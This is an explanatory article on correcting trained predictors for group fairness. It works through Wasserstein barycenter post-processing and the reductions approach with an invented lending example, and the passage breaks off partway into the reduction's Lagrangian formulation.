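# Correcting trained predictors for group fairness: Wasserstein barycenters and reductions to cost-sensitive classification

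## What does it mean to correct a trained predictor for fairness?

In machine learning, group fairness is the study of how a model's outputs differ between demographic groups, such as races or sexes, and how to reduce those differences. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use predictive models to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, succeed in a job, fall ill or commit another crime. A model trained on past records may give one group lower scores overall, or make more mistakes about its members, without anyone intending it. Correcting a trained predictor means changing its outputs to meet a stated condition of equality between the groups, without changing the model itself, which is called the base predictor.

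Barycenter methods move each group's scores to a common average distribution, the Wasserstein barycenter. Reductions instead turn the fairness condition into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes count more than others. Researchers designed reductions to train new models, so a reduction corrects a finished model only when it is applied to that model's scores. Much of the comparison between barycenter methods and reductions depends on distinguishing these two uses of reductions.

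### Scores and decisions

Suppose a lender has a file on each applicant (income, debts, past payments), and a model turns the file into a score, here an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender then makes a decision, usually by approving everyone whose score is above a cut-off. A correction can change the scores, or it can keep the scores and change only the decisions.

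The right cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and imagined a lender for whom lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away someone who would have paid. This lender should approve only people whose chance of avoiding default is at least 82%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the cut-off falls to 50%.

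An invented lender with equal costs will serve as the running example. Three quarters of its applicants belong to a larger group whose scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0. The other quarter belong to a smaller group whose scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. The scores are accurate as probabilities: among people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% repay. With a cut-off of 0.5 the lender gets these results:

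| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants | 75% | 25% |
| Range of scores | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Share who would repay | 60% | 40% |
| Approval rate | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Wrong decisions | 28.75% | 28.75% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 78.1% | 60.9% |
| Approval rate among those who would default | 39.1% | 21.9% |

Approving someone with score *s* is a mistake with probability 1 − *s*, and refusing them is a mistake with probability *s*. Averaging the probability of a mistake over scores from 0.2 to 1.0 gives an error rate of (0.105 + 0.125)/0.8, or 28.75%. The smaller group's scores are the mirror image, so its error rate is the same. The lender is equally accurate for both groups but approves them at very different rates.

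### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

Removing race or sex from the data often does little to make a predictor fairer, because the model can still get the same information from other features. As the textbook chapter *Classification* explains, many ordinary features correlate slightly with group membership, and enough of them together identify the group quite well.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) sorts other remedies in the usual way, by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight. If the altered features carry no information about the group, every model trained on them will give all groups the same distribution of outputs. Otherwise, pre-processing does not generally guarantee a fair model, as Xian and Zhao (2024) point out in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework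 for Group Fairness in Classification*.

In-processing builds the fairness constraint into training. Adversarial debiasing, for example, trains the predictor together with an adversary, a second model trained to predict each person's group from the predictor's output, and penalizes the predictor when the adversary succeeds. In-processing can give the best results because the designer optimizes accuracy under the constraint from the start, but it requires the raw data and control of the training pipeline.

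Post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model without retraining it. Often the user can't retrain the model. A lender that buys credit scores from a vendor receives only the scores, and a company that rents a large model as a service has similarly limited access. Retraining can also take too long. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that a widely used reduction took about ten times as long to fit as the base model alone, while the same post-processing code works with any model that produces scores. Sometimes an audit finds the disparity only after the model is in service. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) lists governance and latency as further reasons not to retrain in fields such as credit, hiring and healthcare.

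Hardt and colleagues, who did much to popularize post-processing, recommended it only when investing in better features and more data is no longer possible. A common objection is that it often sets openly different cut-offs for different groups, which may be unlawful in American consumer lending. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) note in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* that lenders there may use race when designing and auditing a process, but not in the live decision.

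### Five definitions

Let $A$ be the applicant's group, $Y$ the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not), $R$ the score and $\hat Y$ the decision (1 for approval). The conditions below must hold for every pair of groups $a$ and $b$.

**Demographic parity for scores**, also called statistical parity, requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group:

$$P(R \le t \mid A=a) = P(R \le t \mid A=b) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

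The running example fails this test, since a quarter of the smaller group scores below 0.2 and nobody in the larger group does. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) uses this strong form, which barycenter methods are designed to satisfy.

**Demographic parity for decisions** requires only equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=b).$$

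In the example, the gap is 25 percentage points. The smaller group's rate is 0.6 of the larger group's, well below the four-fifths ratio that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies to job selection. If the groups have the same distribution of scores, they will have equal approval rates at any shared cut-off. But a lender can equalize approval rates at one cut-off and still have a wide gap at another.

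**Equalized odds**, also called error rate parity, compares like with like. People who would repay must have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and so must people who would default:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1.$$

The example violates both halves, with approval rates of 78.1% against 60.9% among good payers and 39.1% against 21.9% among defaulters. Hardt and colleagues proposed the criterion because they saw two faults in demographic parity. Demographic parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another, so long as the approval rates match, and it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ. Their weaker variant, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition on people who would repay. Both versions take the recorded outcome as the measure of who deserves approval. As *Classification*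 stresses, equal error rates do little good if that record itself reflects past injustice.

**Calibration within groups** means that the score is right as a probability in each group separately:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=s, A=a) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The invented lender's scores already have this property by assumption, since 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay in either group. Without it, a decision-maker would have a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the person's group.

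**The Bayes score** is the true probability of the outcome given everything the model may use, with $X$ for the applicant's file:

$$r^*(x,a) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x, A=a).$$

If seven in ten people with the same file and group repay, their Bayes score is 0.7. When the outcome is a quantity such as a salary, the true average replaces the probability. A Bayes score is always calibrated within groups, but a calibrated score may be far from the Bayes score. For example, a model that gave 0.6 to every member of the larger group and 0.4 to every member of the smaller one would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish between members of the same group. The error figures in the example require only calibration, because they describe a rule that uses only the score. Guarantees that a corrected model is the most accurate fair model possible with the same information usually assume that the correction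 starts from the Bayes score, which is unknown in practice but which good models approximate.

### Why the aims conflict

If a score is calibrated within groups, its average in each group equals the share of that group who repay. In the example those averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Demographic parity requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups, and therefore the same average, so a score can satisfy both conditions only if the groups repay at equal rates. When the rates differ, any method that moves the scores to a common distribution leaves at least one group miscalibrated.

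Calibration also conflicts with error-rate conditions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that when scores are calibrated within groups, people with the same outcome can receive the same average score in both groups only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately hardly weakens this result. In the example, good payers average 0.69 in the larger group and 0.53 in the smaller. The theorem explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of re-arrest. Critics showed that its errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, and defenders correctly replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both.

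A lender can keep its calibrated scores unchanged and still make decisions that satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds, by using different cut-offs for different groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) first equalizes error rates by post-processing, then changes the stakes of the classification, and so people's behavior, to remove the remaining conflict with predictive parity (the condition that approved people repay at the same rate in each group).

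The choice of criterion can substantially affect the lender's profit. On the 2003 credit scores, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures apply to one score and one assumed ratio of costs. They may also understate the achievable profit, because the published data allowed Hardt and colleagues to choose cut-offs but not to retrain the predictor.

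### Chance, and the price of fairness

Some corrections decide cases partly by lot. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, define a randomized classifier as a probability distribution $Q$ over ordinary decision rules. For each applicant the lender draws a rule $h$ from $Q$ and applies it, so the overall error is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{err}(Q) = \sum_h Q(h)\,\mathrm{err}(h).$$

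Approval rates average in the same way. Suppose the invented lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant and either uses the 0.5 cut-off or approves without looking. Approving everyone leaves no gap between groups but has an error of 45%, because 55% of all applicants repay. The mixture halves the gap to 12.5 points and raises the error to about 36.9%. Shifting the two groups' cut-offs would reach the same gap with far fewer mistakes. Randomizing is useful when fixed cut-offs cannot meet the condition exactly, for instance when many applicants share one score or when the lender must equalize two error rates at once. However, two applicants with identical files may then get different answers.

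The accuracy-fairness frontier is the curve that gives the lowest attainable error for each gap a regulator or lender is willing to permit. In the example, it starts at a gap of 25 points and an error of 28.75%, and the error rises as the permitted gap shrinks. The excess error is the difference between this error and that of the best unconstrained rule. A fair comparison of two methods has to use the same permitted gap for both. Cruz and Hardt argue that many published comparisons did not, because they held post-processing to exact equality while allowing other methods some gap, or that they started the methods from base models of different quality.

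A frontier also depends on which rules are available. If the scores are fixed, the lender can choose only among rules that use the score and perhaps the group. A lender who retrains the predictor can use the applicant's whole file and may find better trade-offs.

### Which part each method changes

Barycenter methods are post-processing methods. The procedure of Chzhen and colleagues takes any base predictor, finds the rank of a person's score within their group, and averages the scores at that rank in each group. It needs a sample of files with group labels, but no record of who repaid.

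The reduction of Agarwal and colleagues normally involves retraining. It runs a learning algorithm repeatedly on the training data, with new costs each time, and each run produces a new classifier. They describe the method as treating the classifier as a black box, but the black box is the learning algorithm, which the user must still be able to run. A user who has only a vendor's finished model cannot do this. For this reason, Xian and Zhao class reductions as in-processing.

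A reduction becomes a post-processing method if the learner is restricted to rules whose only inputs are the frozen score and, where permitted, the group. Globus-Harris and colleagues come close to this. They fix one score function and search for one number per group, which shifts the cut-off, without calling a learning algorithm again. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, apply the general idea more widely, with a recipe for turning any in-processing method that adds a fairness penalty to its training objective into a post-processing one.

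A reduction's accuracy guarantee depends on how the reduction is used. The guarantee is for the lowest error, on the data at hand, among randomized combinations of the rules its learner can choose from. If the learner can fit new models to the applicants' full files, the guarantee covers all those models. If the learner has only the base predictor's fixed scores, the guarantee covers only the ways of using those scores, and the reduction can't recover what the base predictor failed to learn about an applicant.

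## How does a Wasserstein barycenter make scores fair?

A barycenter method gives every group the same distribution of scores. Any shared distribution satisfies demographic parity, but some are useless for deciding whom to approve, such as one in which every applicant scores 0.55. The barycenter is the shared distribution that the groups can reach with the least change to their scores. When the lender measures error by squared differences, using the barycenter also loses the least accuracy.

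### Distance and rank

Imagine turning one group's scores into another's by moving each person's score up or down, where a move from $u$ to $v$ costs $(u-v)^2$. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the lowest average cost of doing this:

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(U,V)\sim\pi}\,(U-V)^2.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two distributions, and $\pi$ is a coupling, meaning a way of pairing scores from $\mu$ with scores from $\nu$.

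On a line, the coupling that minimizes the total squared change in scores keeps people in order. Suppose two people score 0.3 and 0.5, and one must move to 0.4 and the other to 0.8. The total squared change is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 if they keep their order and 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26 if they swap. In general, if $u_1<u_2$ and $v_1<v_2$, swapping adds $2(u_2-u_1)(v_2-v_1)$ to the total, which is positive. The best coupling therefore swaps no pairs, so it sends the lowest score to the lowest, the median to the median and the highest to the highest.

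Let $F_\mu(u)$ be the share of scores in $\mu$ that are at or below $u$, which is the rank of $u$. The quantile function $F_\mu^{-1}(t)$ runs the other way and gives the score at rank $t$. The best map sends $u$ to $F_\nu^{-1}(F_\mu(u))$, the score with the same rank in the other distribution, and the distance becomes

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = \int_0^1 \left(F_\mu^{-1}(t) - F_\nu^{-1}(t)\right)^2 dt.$$

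In the running example, the larger group's score at rank $t$ is $0.2+0.8t$ and the smaller group's is $0.8t$. They differ by 0.2 at every rank, so the squared distance is 0.04.

The barycenter is the distribution $\nu$ that minimizes $\sum_a p_a W_2^2(\mu_a,\nu)$, where $p_a$ is group $a$'s share of the population and $\mu_a$ is its distribution of scores. The integral splits this into a separate problem at each rank, where the number with the smallest weighted squared distance to the groups' scores is their weighted average. For the lender, that average is 0.75(0.2 + 0.8*t*) + 0.25(0.8*t*) = 0.15 + 0.8*t*, so the barycenter is spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.95 and keeps the shape that the two groups share. Pooling all the applicants' scores would instead give a distribution from 0 to 1 that is thin at both ends.

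### The most accurate fair score

In 2020 Chzhen and colleagues proved that the barycenter gives the most accurate scores possible under demographic parity. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, reached the same result independently. Let $r^*(x,a)$ be the Bayes score, let $\mu_a$ be its distribution in group $a$, and suppose that each $\mu_a$ has a density, which rules out many people sharing one exact score. Then

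$$\min_{g\ \text{fair}} \mathbb{E}\left(r^*(X,A)-g(X,A)\right)^2 = \min_\nu \sum_a p_a W_2^2(\mu_a,\nu),$$

and the fair score that achieves the minimum is

$$g^*(x,a) = \sum_b p_b\, F_b^{-1}\!\left(F_a(r^*(x,a))\right).$$

A person's fair score depends on their rank within their own group. It is the average of the scores at that rank in every group, weighted by group size.

The left side of the theorem is the excess squared error. Because the Bayes score is the true average outcome, the squared error of any score $g$ is the Bayes score's error plus $\mathbb{E}(r^*-g)^2$. The most accurate fair score is therefore the one closest to the Bayes score.

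The proof first shows that no fair score can have a lower excess error than the right side. A fair score $g$ has the same distribution $\nu$ in every group. Within group $a$, pairing each person's Bayes score with their fair score gives a coupling of $\mu_a$ with $\nu$. The average squared difference between the paired scores is at least $W_2^2(\mu_a,\nu)$, the minimum over all couplings. Averaging over groups gives an excess error of at least $\sum_a p_a W_2^2(\mu_a,\nu)$, and the barycenter is the choice of $\nu$ that minimizes this sum.

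Mapping each group's scores to the barycenter by matching ranks gives a fair score that attains the lower bound. Since $\mu_a$ has a density, ranks within each group are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the mapped scores have exactly the same distribution in every group, which makes the score fair. The score attains the lower bound because matching ranks is the optimal coupling.

Only this last part needs a density. If a tenth of a group shares one score, those people occupy a range of ranks, and Le Gouic and colleagues randomly assign each of them a rank within that range. Their lower bound also holds for other fairness conditions that depend only on each group's distribution of outputs, such as a cap on how much group averages may vary. They leave open how to compute the best score under such conditions.

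For the invented lender, every score in the larger group falls by 0.05 and every score in the smaller group rises by 0.15. The excess squared error is 0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.15² = 0.0075. The original scores have a squared error of about 0.187, because nobody can predict repayment perfectly, so parity raises the error by 4%. (The theorem applies here because, for a correction that sees nothing but the score and the group, a calibrated score is the Bayes score.)

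### What happens to individuals

Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula with salaries. You are matched with the person in the other group who has the same rank as you, and you both receive the average of your market salaries, weighted by group size. If the other person's group is larger and better paid, the two new salaries add up to more than the two old ones. In the lender's case, one member of each matched pair gains 0.15 and the other loses 0.05, so their combined score rises by 0.10. The total over all applicants does not change, because three people lose 0.05 for every one who gains 0.15.

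Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove in general that weighting by group size leaves the population's average score unchanged. The correction also preserves the order of scores within each group. This protects people from arbitrary reversals, but if the base predictor ranks a group's members badly, the corrected scores rank them just as badly.

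Group size is a natural weight but not the only possible one. Using other weights amounts to counting some groups' errors for more than their numbers, and Chzhen and Schreuder describe the choice as a social one. The lender could use any of these:

| Weights (larger, smaller) | Change in larger group | Change in smaller group | Average score | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares (0.75, 0.25) | −0.05 | +0.15 | 0.55 | 0.0075 |
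| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Inverse to shares (0.25, 0.75) | −0.15 | +0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0175 |

All three satisfy demographic parity. The last two understate how many applicants will repay, since the true figure is 55%.

### The procedure

In practice nobody knows the Bayes score or the groups' exact distributions. Chzhen and colleagues substitute the base predictor for the Bayes score and estimate the distributions from unlabeled files, meaning files that record each person's group but not the outcome. Their algorithm has a preparation stage, which the lender runs once:

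1. Split each group's files into two halves, one for finding ranks and one for looking up scores.
2. Run the base predictor on every file and add a tiny random number to each score. Chzhen and colleagues suggest a number between −0.00001 and 0.00001. This jitter breaks ties, which are common with predictors such as decision trees that give many people the same score.
3. Sort the scores in each half.

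For a new applicant, the lender computes the base score, adds jitter, and finds the jittered score's position in the ranking half of the applicant's own group. The lender then reads the score at the corresponding position in the lookup half of every group and averages these scores, weighting each by its group's share.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 files from each group, and an applicant from the smaller group scores 0.6. About 375 of the 500 ranking files from that group score lower, which puts the applicant at rank 0.75. In the lookup halves, the score at that rank is about 0.6 for the smaller group and 0.8 for the larger. The corrected score is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.75.

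Sorting is the only sizable computation, and each new applicant requires only a quick search of a sorted list. Splitting the files keeps the chance variation in the ranks separate from the chance variation in the lookup table, and the fairness guarantees depend on this separation.

### How fair the corrected scores are

Chzhen and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the corrected score $\hat g$ can depart from demographic parity. Both bounds hold for any population and for a base predictor of any quality.

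Let $n$ be the number of files from whichever group has fewer. If the probabilities cover the random draw of the files as well as the new applicant, then for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$\sup_t \left|P(\hat g\le t\mid A=a) - P(\hat g\le t\mid A=b)\right| \le \frac{2}{n+2}.$$

Here sup denotes the largest gap over all cut-offs $t$. When both groups have the same number of files, the gap is exactly zero. The proof uses the fact that, once jitter has removed ties, a new member of a group is equally likely to take any rank among a random sample from that group.

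The other bound treats the files, $D$, as fixed when it measures the gap, and only then averages over possible sets of files:

$$\mathbb{E}_D \sup_t \left|P(\hat g\le t\mid A=a, D) - P(\hat g\le t\mid A=b, D)\right| \le \frac{6}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

Once the files are fixed, a new member is no longer equally likely to land in each position. The proof therefore uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the average distance between a random sample's distribution and the population's.

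With 1,000 files, the bound is about 0.002 for the gap averaged over all possible draws of files, and about 0.19 for the gap from a single draw. The first bound is much smaller because errors from different draws can cancel. Suppose the 500 ranking files from the smaller group happen to have unusually high scores. Every future applicant from that group will then get a rank that is slightly too low. Another draw might err in the opposite direction, and across all possible draws these errors almost vanish. But a lender draws its files once and uses them for everyone, so the error in that draw remains. Halving that error takes four times as many files, because it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

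The bound of 0.19 is therefore the relevant one for a lender, though it is cautious. With 500 ranking files per group, the expected gap is about 0.055, the same as the average largest gap between two random samples of 500 people from one population. A five-point gap in such a system therefore does not show that the procedure has failed. Small groups are a more serious problem, because with 50 files the bound is 0.84, which guarantees almost nothing.

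Chzhen and Schreuder later added a little more randomness to the ranks, which makes the averaged gap exactly zero even when the groups have different numbers of files. Their change does not remove the error from drawing the files only once.

### How accurate the corrected scores are

A constant score is perfectly fair, so a fairness bound needs an accuracy bound beside it. Chzhen and colleagues bound the average absolute difference between the corrected score and the best fair score:

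$$\mathbb{E}\,|g^*(X,A)-\hat g(X,A)| \;\lesssim\; \max\left\{ b_m^{-1/2},\; \sum_a p_a N_a^{-1/2},\; \sqrt{K/N} \right\}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor, so the bound gives a rate of improvement but not a specific value. The term $b_m^{-1/2}$ is the base predictor's error after training on $m$ labeled records. The middle term is the error from estimating each group's distribution from $N_a$ files, and the last is the error from estimating the shares of $K$ groups from $N$ people. Unlabeled files are usually cheap to collect. Once there are enough of them, the base predictor's own error dominates, and collecting more files for the correction won't help.

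The bound requires the base predictor to be close to the Bayes score for almost every kind of file, with large errors very rare. It also requires the density of Bayes scores in each group to have an upper limit and a positive lower limit across the group's range of scores. The invented lender's groups meet this condition because their scores are spread evenly. A group with one cluster of scores near 0.2, another near 0.8 and nobody between them does not meet it, and a small error in someone's rank could move their score from one cluster to the other. Chzhen and colleagues concede that the positive lower limit is a strong assumption, but they expect that a weaker one would do, and their experiments gave good results without it.

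Chzhen and Schreuder removed the requirement that the base predictor be accurate on each file. They show that the corrected score's average absolute error is at most a constant times the base predictor's, plus error from sampling and jitter. Their bound for squared error is weaker, and they do not know whether either bound is the best possible.

### Moving part of the way

A lender may decide that full parity costs too much accuracy. Chzhen and Schreuder worked out the best compromise. They measure unfairness by the weighted squared distance from the groups' score distributions to their barycenter:

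$$U(f)=\min_\nu \sum_a p_a W_2^2(\mu_{f,a},\nu),$$

where $\mu_{f,a}$ is the distribution of the score $f$ in group $a$. By the theorem above, the unfairness of the Bayes score equals the excess squared error of full parity, which is 0.0075 for the lender. Now suppose the lender permits a fraction $\alpha$ of the original unfairness. The most accurate score that meets this limit is a simple blend of the original and the fair score:

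$$f_\alpha = \sqrt{\alpha}\, r^* + (1-\sqrt{\alpha})\, g^*,$$

with excess error $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\, U(r^*)$.

If every score moves halfway to its fair value, then $\sqrt\alpha = 1/2$ and a quarter of the unfairness remains. Scores in the lender's larger group fall by 0.025 and scores in its smaller group rise by 0.075. The excess error is 0.001875, a quarter of what it would be if the scores moved all the way.

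The triangle inequality explains why no other score does better. The square root of $U$ behaves like a distance from the groups' score distributions to a common point. These distributions start $\sqrt{U(r^*)}$ away from their barycenter. Bringing them within $\sqrt{\alpha\, U(r^*)}$ of any common point requires moving them by at least the difference between these two distances, and moving them straight toward the barycenter achieves that minimum. So on the accuracy-fairness frontier for this measure, the square root of the excess error plus the square root of the remaining unfairness equals $\sqrt{U(r^*)}$.

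Chzhen and Schreuder emphasize that the first reductions in unfairness add little error, with halving it adding only about 8.6% as much as removing it. That figure is correct, but it makes the trade-off look better than it is because unfairness is measured as a squared distance, and halving the square leaves 71% of the distance. The lender's groups would still differ by 0.14 at each rank, down from 0.20, and the gap in approval rates at a cut-off of 0.5 would fall only from 25 points to 17.7. Halving the approval gap requires moving the groups halfway, which is still a good trade-off because it adds only a quarter of the error of removing the unfairness completely.

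The squared Wasserstein measure also depends on the scale of the scores. If a company doubles every salary, the measure of unfairness quadruples, whereas the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions stays the same. Chzhen and Schreuder consider this an advantage of their measure. This seems right for pay, since the gap in money has doubled. It matters less for lending, because a lender could double every score and the cut-off without changing any decision.

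The choice of measure also determines whose scores change. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) compares the Wasserstein measure with total variation, which counts the share of people whose scores have no match in the other group and ignores how far apart the scores are. Under the Wasserstein measure, everyone's score moves part of the way. Under total variation, moving two people's scores closer together achieves nothing unless they become identical, so the best partial correction equalizes pairs whose scores can be made identical with small changes and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Generali Lince and colleagues link the Wasserstein version to egalitarian ideas of a shared burden and the total variation version to sufficientarian ones, which aim for equality for as many people as possible. In their tests on law school and crime data, correcting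 with the Wasserstein penalty gave the better trade-off even when they judged the results by total variation.

### Several outputs at once

Many models produce more than one number. A college might predict an applicant's chance of accepting an offer and their chance of completing the degree. Correcting each number separately can leave a large disparity in the combination. Suppose half of group A scores high on both outputs and half scores low on both, while half of group B scores high only on the first output and half only on the second. Each output satisfies demographic parity on its own, because half of each group scores high on it. Yet a college that requires high scores on both will admit half of group A and nobody from group B. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*, use a similar example to argue that the joint distribution of all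 the outputs should be the same in every group.

The theorem and the rule for partial correction still hold after this change. The excess error is still the weighted squared distance to the barycenter, and the best fair output still comes from sending each group to the barycenter by the map that minimizes the average squared distance scores move. But sorting no longer finds that map, because there is no natural way to rank an applicant with scores of 0.3 and 0.8 against one with 0.6 and 0.5. A computer has to search for the map by comparing every person in one sample with every person in another.

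The barycenter itself is even harder to compute. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Li and colleagues use Lindheim's approximation, which finds the optimal transport map between each pair of groups, uses these maps to send each person's outputs to every group, and averages the results. The total squared distance to this approximate barycenter is at most twice the true minimum.

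Another problem is that the map covers only the people in the sample, not new applicants. Li and colleagues give a new applicant a weighted average of the corrected outputs of people in the same group whose original outputs were similar. Averaging over a narrower range of original outputs reduces the error from including dissimilar people, but it increases the error from having only a sample.

The number of outputs also affects how much data the correction needs. Under the bound that Li and colleagues cite, halving the squared distance between a sample and its population takes about four times as many files with up to three outputs and 32 times as many with ten. They also corrected image representations of 128 numbers each, a size at which the bound offers no practical assurance. On photographs and chest X-rays, the joint correction still left less unfairness than correcting each output separately,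 at the same accuracy.

### Parity at a few chosen scores

Full parity changes every score, including those far from any decision threshold. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, argue that this is often stricter than required. European and British pay rules require employers to report gaps at the median and quartiles, and lending audits compare approval rates at the cut-offs in use. They therefore require parity only at chosen thresholds $z_1,\dots,z_M$. In one version, the user sets the share of each group that must fall below each threshold. In another, the share of each group below a threshold only has to match that of the whole population.

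Their method restricts corrected scores to a grid of evenly spaced values and gives each person the value $y$ that minimizes

$$p_a\,(y-r^*(x,a))^2 + \sum_{m=1}^M \lambda_{a,m}\,\mathbf{1}\{y\le z_m\}.$$

The last factor equals 1 if $y$ is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_{a,m}$ acts as a penalty on members of group $a$ for scoring at or below threshold $m$, or as a reward if it is negative. The procedure uses unlabeled files to find the multipliers that make the groups' shares match.

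For the invented lender, suppose parity is required only at the cut-off of 0.5. The solution that adds the least squared error raises members of the smaller group who score between 0.373 and 0.5 to just above the cut-off, and lowers members of the larger group who score between 0.5 and 0.573 to just below it. Everyone else keeps their score. Both groups then have an approval rate of 53.3%, and the excess squared error is about 0.0003, less than a twentieth of the excess under full parity.

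But this correction is really a change of decisions at one cut-off, recorded as a change of scores. If the lender later raises its cut-off to 0.6, it will approve 50% of the larger group and 25% of the smaller, just as it would have without the correction. About 16% of the smaller group now have almost the same score, although their chances of repaying range from 37% to 50%, so a lender that also used the scores to set interest rates would misjudge their risk.

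Charpentier and colleagues prove that the expected violation at the chosen thresholds is at most a constant times $\sqrt{1/N}+G^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of unlabeled files and $G$ the number of grid values. As with the full barycenter, this holds for any base predictor. A finer grid makes the scores more accurate but weakens the fairness guarantee. They recommend $G=N^{1/3}$ as a compromise, which makes the bound shrink like $N^{-1/3}$, more slowly than the barycenter's $N^{-1/2}$. Their simulations used 201 grid values and at most 4,000 files, for which $G^2/N$ is above 10. Since a violation cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative there unless its unstated constant is very small. The evidence that the method works at these sizes is that it substantially reduced the gaps at the chosen thresholds in the simulations.

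Charpentier and colleagues warn that a company could choose its thresholds to hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution. They recommend that users publish the thresholds, test how other thresholds would change the results, and check for disparities that the constraints do not cover.

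## How does the reduction to cost-sensitive classification work?

The method for parity at a few chosen thresholds assigns each group a penalty for falling below a threshold and uses these penalties to adjust finished scores. The reduction that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018 also uses penalties, but applies them to the training data. It changes the cost of approving each past applicant, trains an ordinary classifier on those costs, measures how unfair the result is, and repeats with new costs. The final rule is a mixture of the classifiers trained along the way. The reduction requires only a cost-sensitive learning algorithm, which accepts a separate cost for each possible answer on each example. This algorithm, called the learner, needs no information about fairness or groups.

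### Fairness as a set of averages

Let $h(X)$ be 1 if the classifier approves an applicant and 0 if it refuses. The reduction can enforce any condition that takes the form of linear inequalities between conditional averages:

$$M\mu(h) \le c, \qquad \text{where } \mu_j(h) \text{ is the average of } g_j \text{ given } \mathcal{E}_j.$$

Each $\mathcal{E}_j$ is an event, such as "the applicant belongs to the smaller group". The quantity $g_j$ may depend on an applicant's file, group, outcome and decision. Usually it is just the decision $h(X)$, so its average is an approval rate. The matrix $M$ says which averages to compare, and $c$ says how far apart they may be. For demographic parity with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, there are two inequalities per group:

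$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid A=a] - \mathbb{E}[h] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[h] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid A=a] \le \varepsilon.$$

Equalized odds has the same pair of inequalities twice for each group, once among people who would repay and once among people who would default. With two groups, demographic parity has four inequalities and equalized odds has eight.

These inequalities compare each group with the whole population, so the gap between two groups can be larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, gives the maximum gap as twice the tolerance. With only two groups, the gap can reach that maximum only if they are the same size. The invented lender's smaller group makes up a quarter of applicants, so its approval rate differs from the overall rate by three quarters of the gap. A tolerance of 3 points therefore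 allows a gap of 4 points.

The event $\mathcal{E}_j$ must not depend on the classifier. This rules out predictive parity, which compares repayment rates among the people the classifier approves, and calibration, which compares them among people with the same score. The restriction matters because the method averages over classifiers. Suppose one rule approves 10 members of a group, of whom 9 repay, and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay. If the lender picks a rule by coin toss, the expected numbers are 50 approvals and 27 repayments, a repayment rate of 54%, whereas the average of the two rules' own rates is 70%. Approval rates do average correctly, because they are taken over the same group whichever rule the lender picks.

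A user can impose several criteria at once. If the criteria contradict each other, however, the guarantees become empty.

### A game over prices

The aim is to find the randomized classifier $Q$ with the fewest errors among those that satisfy the inequalities. The Lagrangian turns this into a problem without constraints by putting a price $\lambda_k \ge 0$ on violating each one:

$$L(Q,\lambda) = \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\left(\hat\gamma_k(Q) - \hat c_k\right).$$

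Here $\hat\gamma_k(Q)$ is the left side of inequality $k$, $\hat c_k$ is the permitted amount, and the hats mark quantities measured on the training data.

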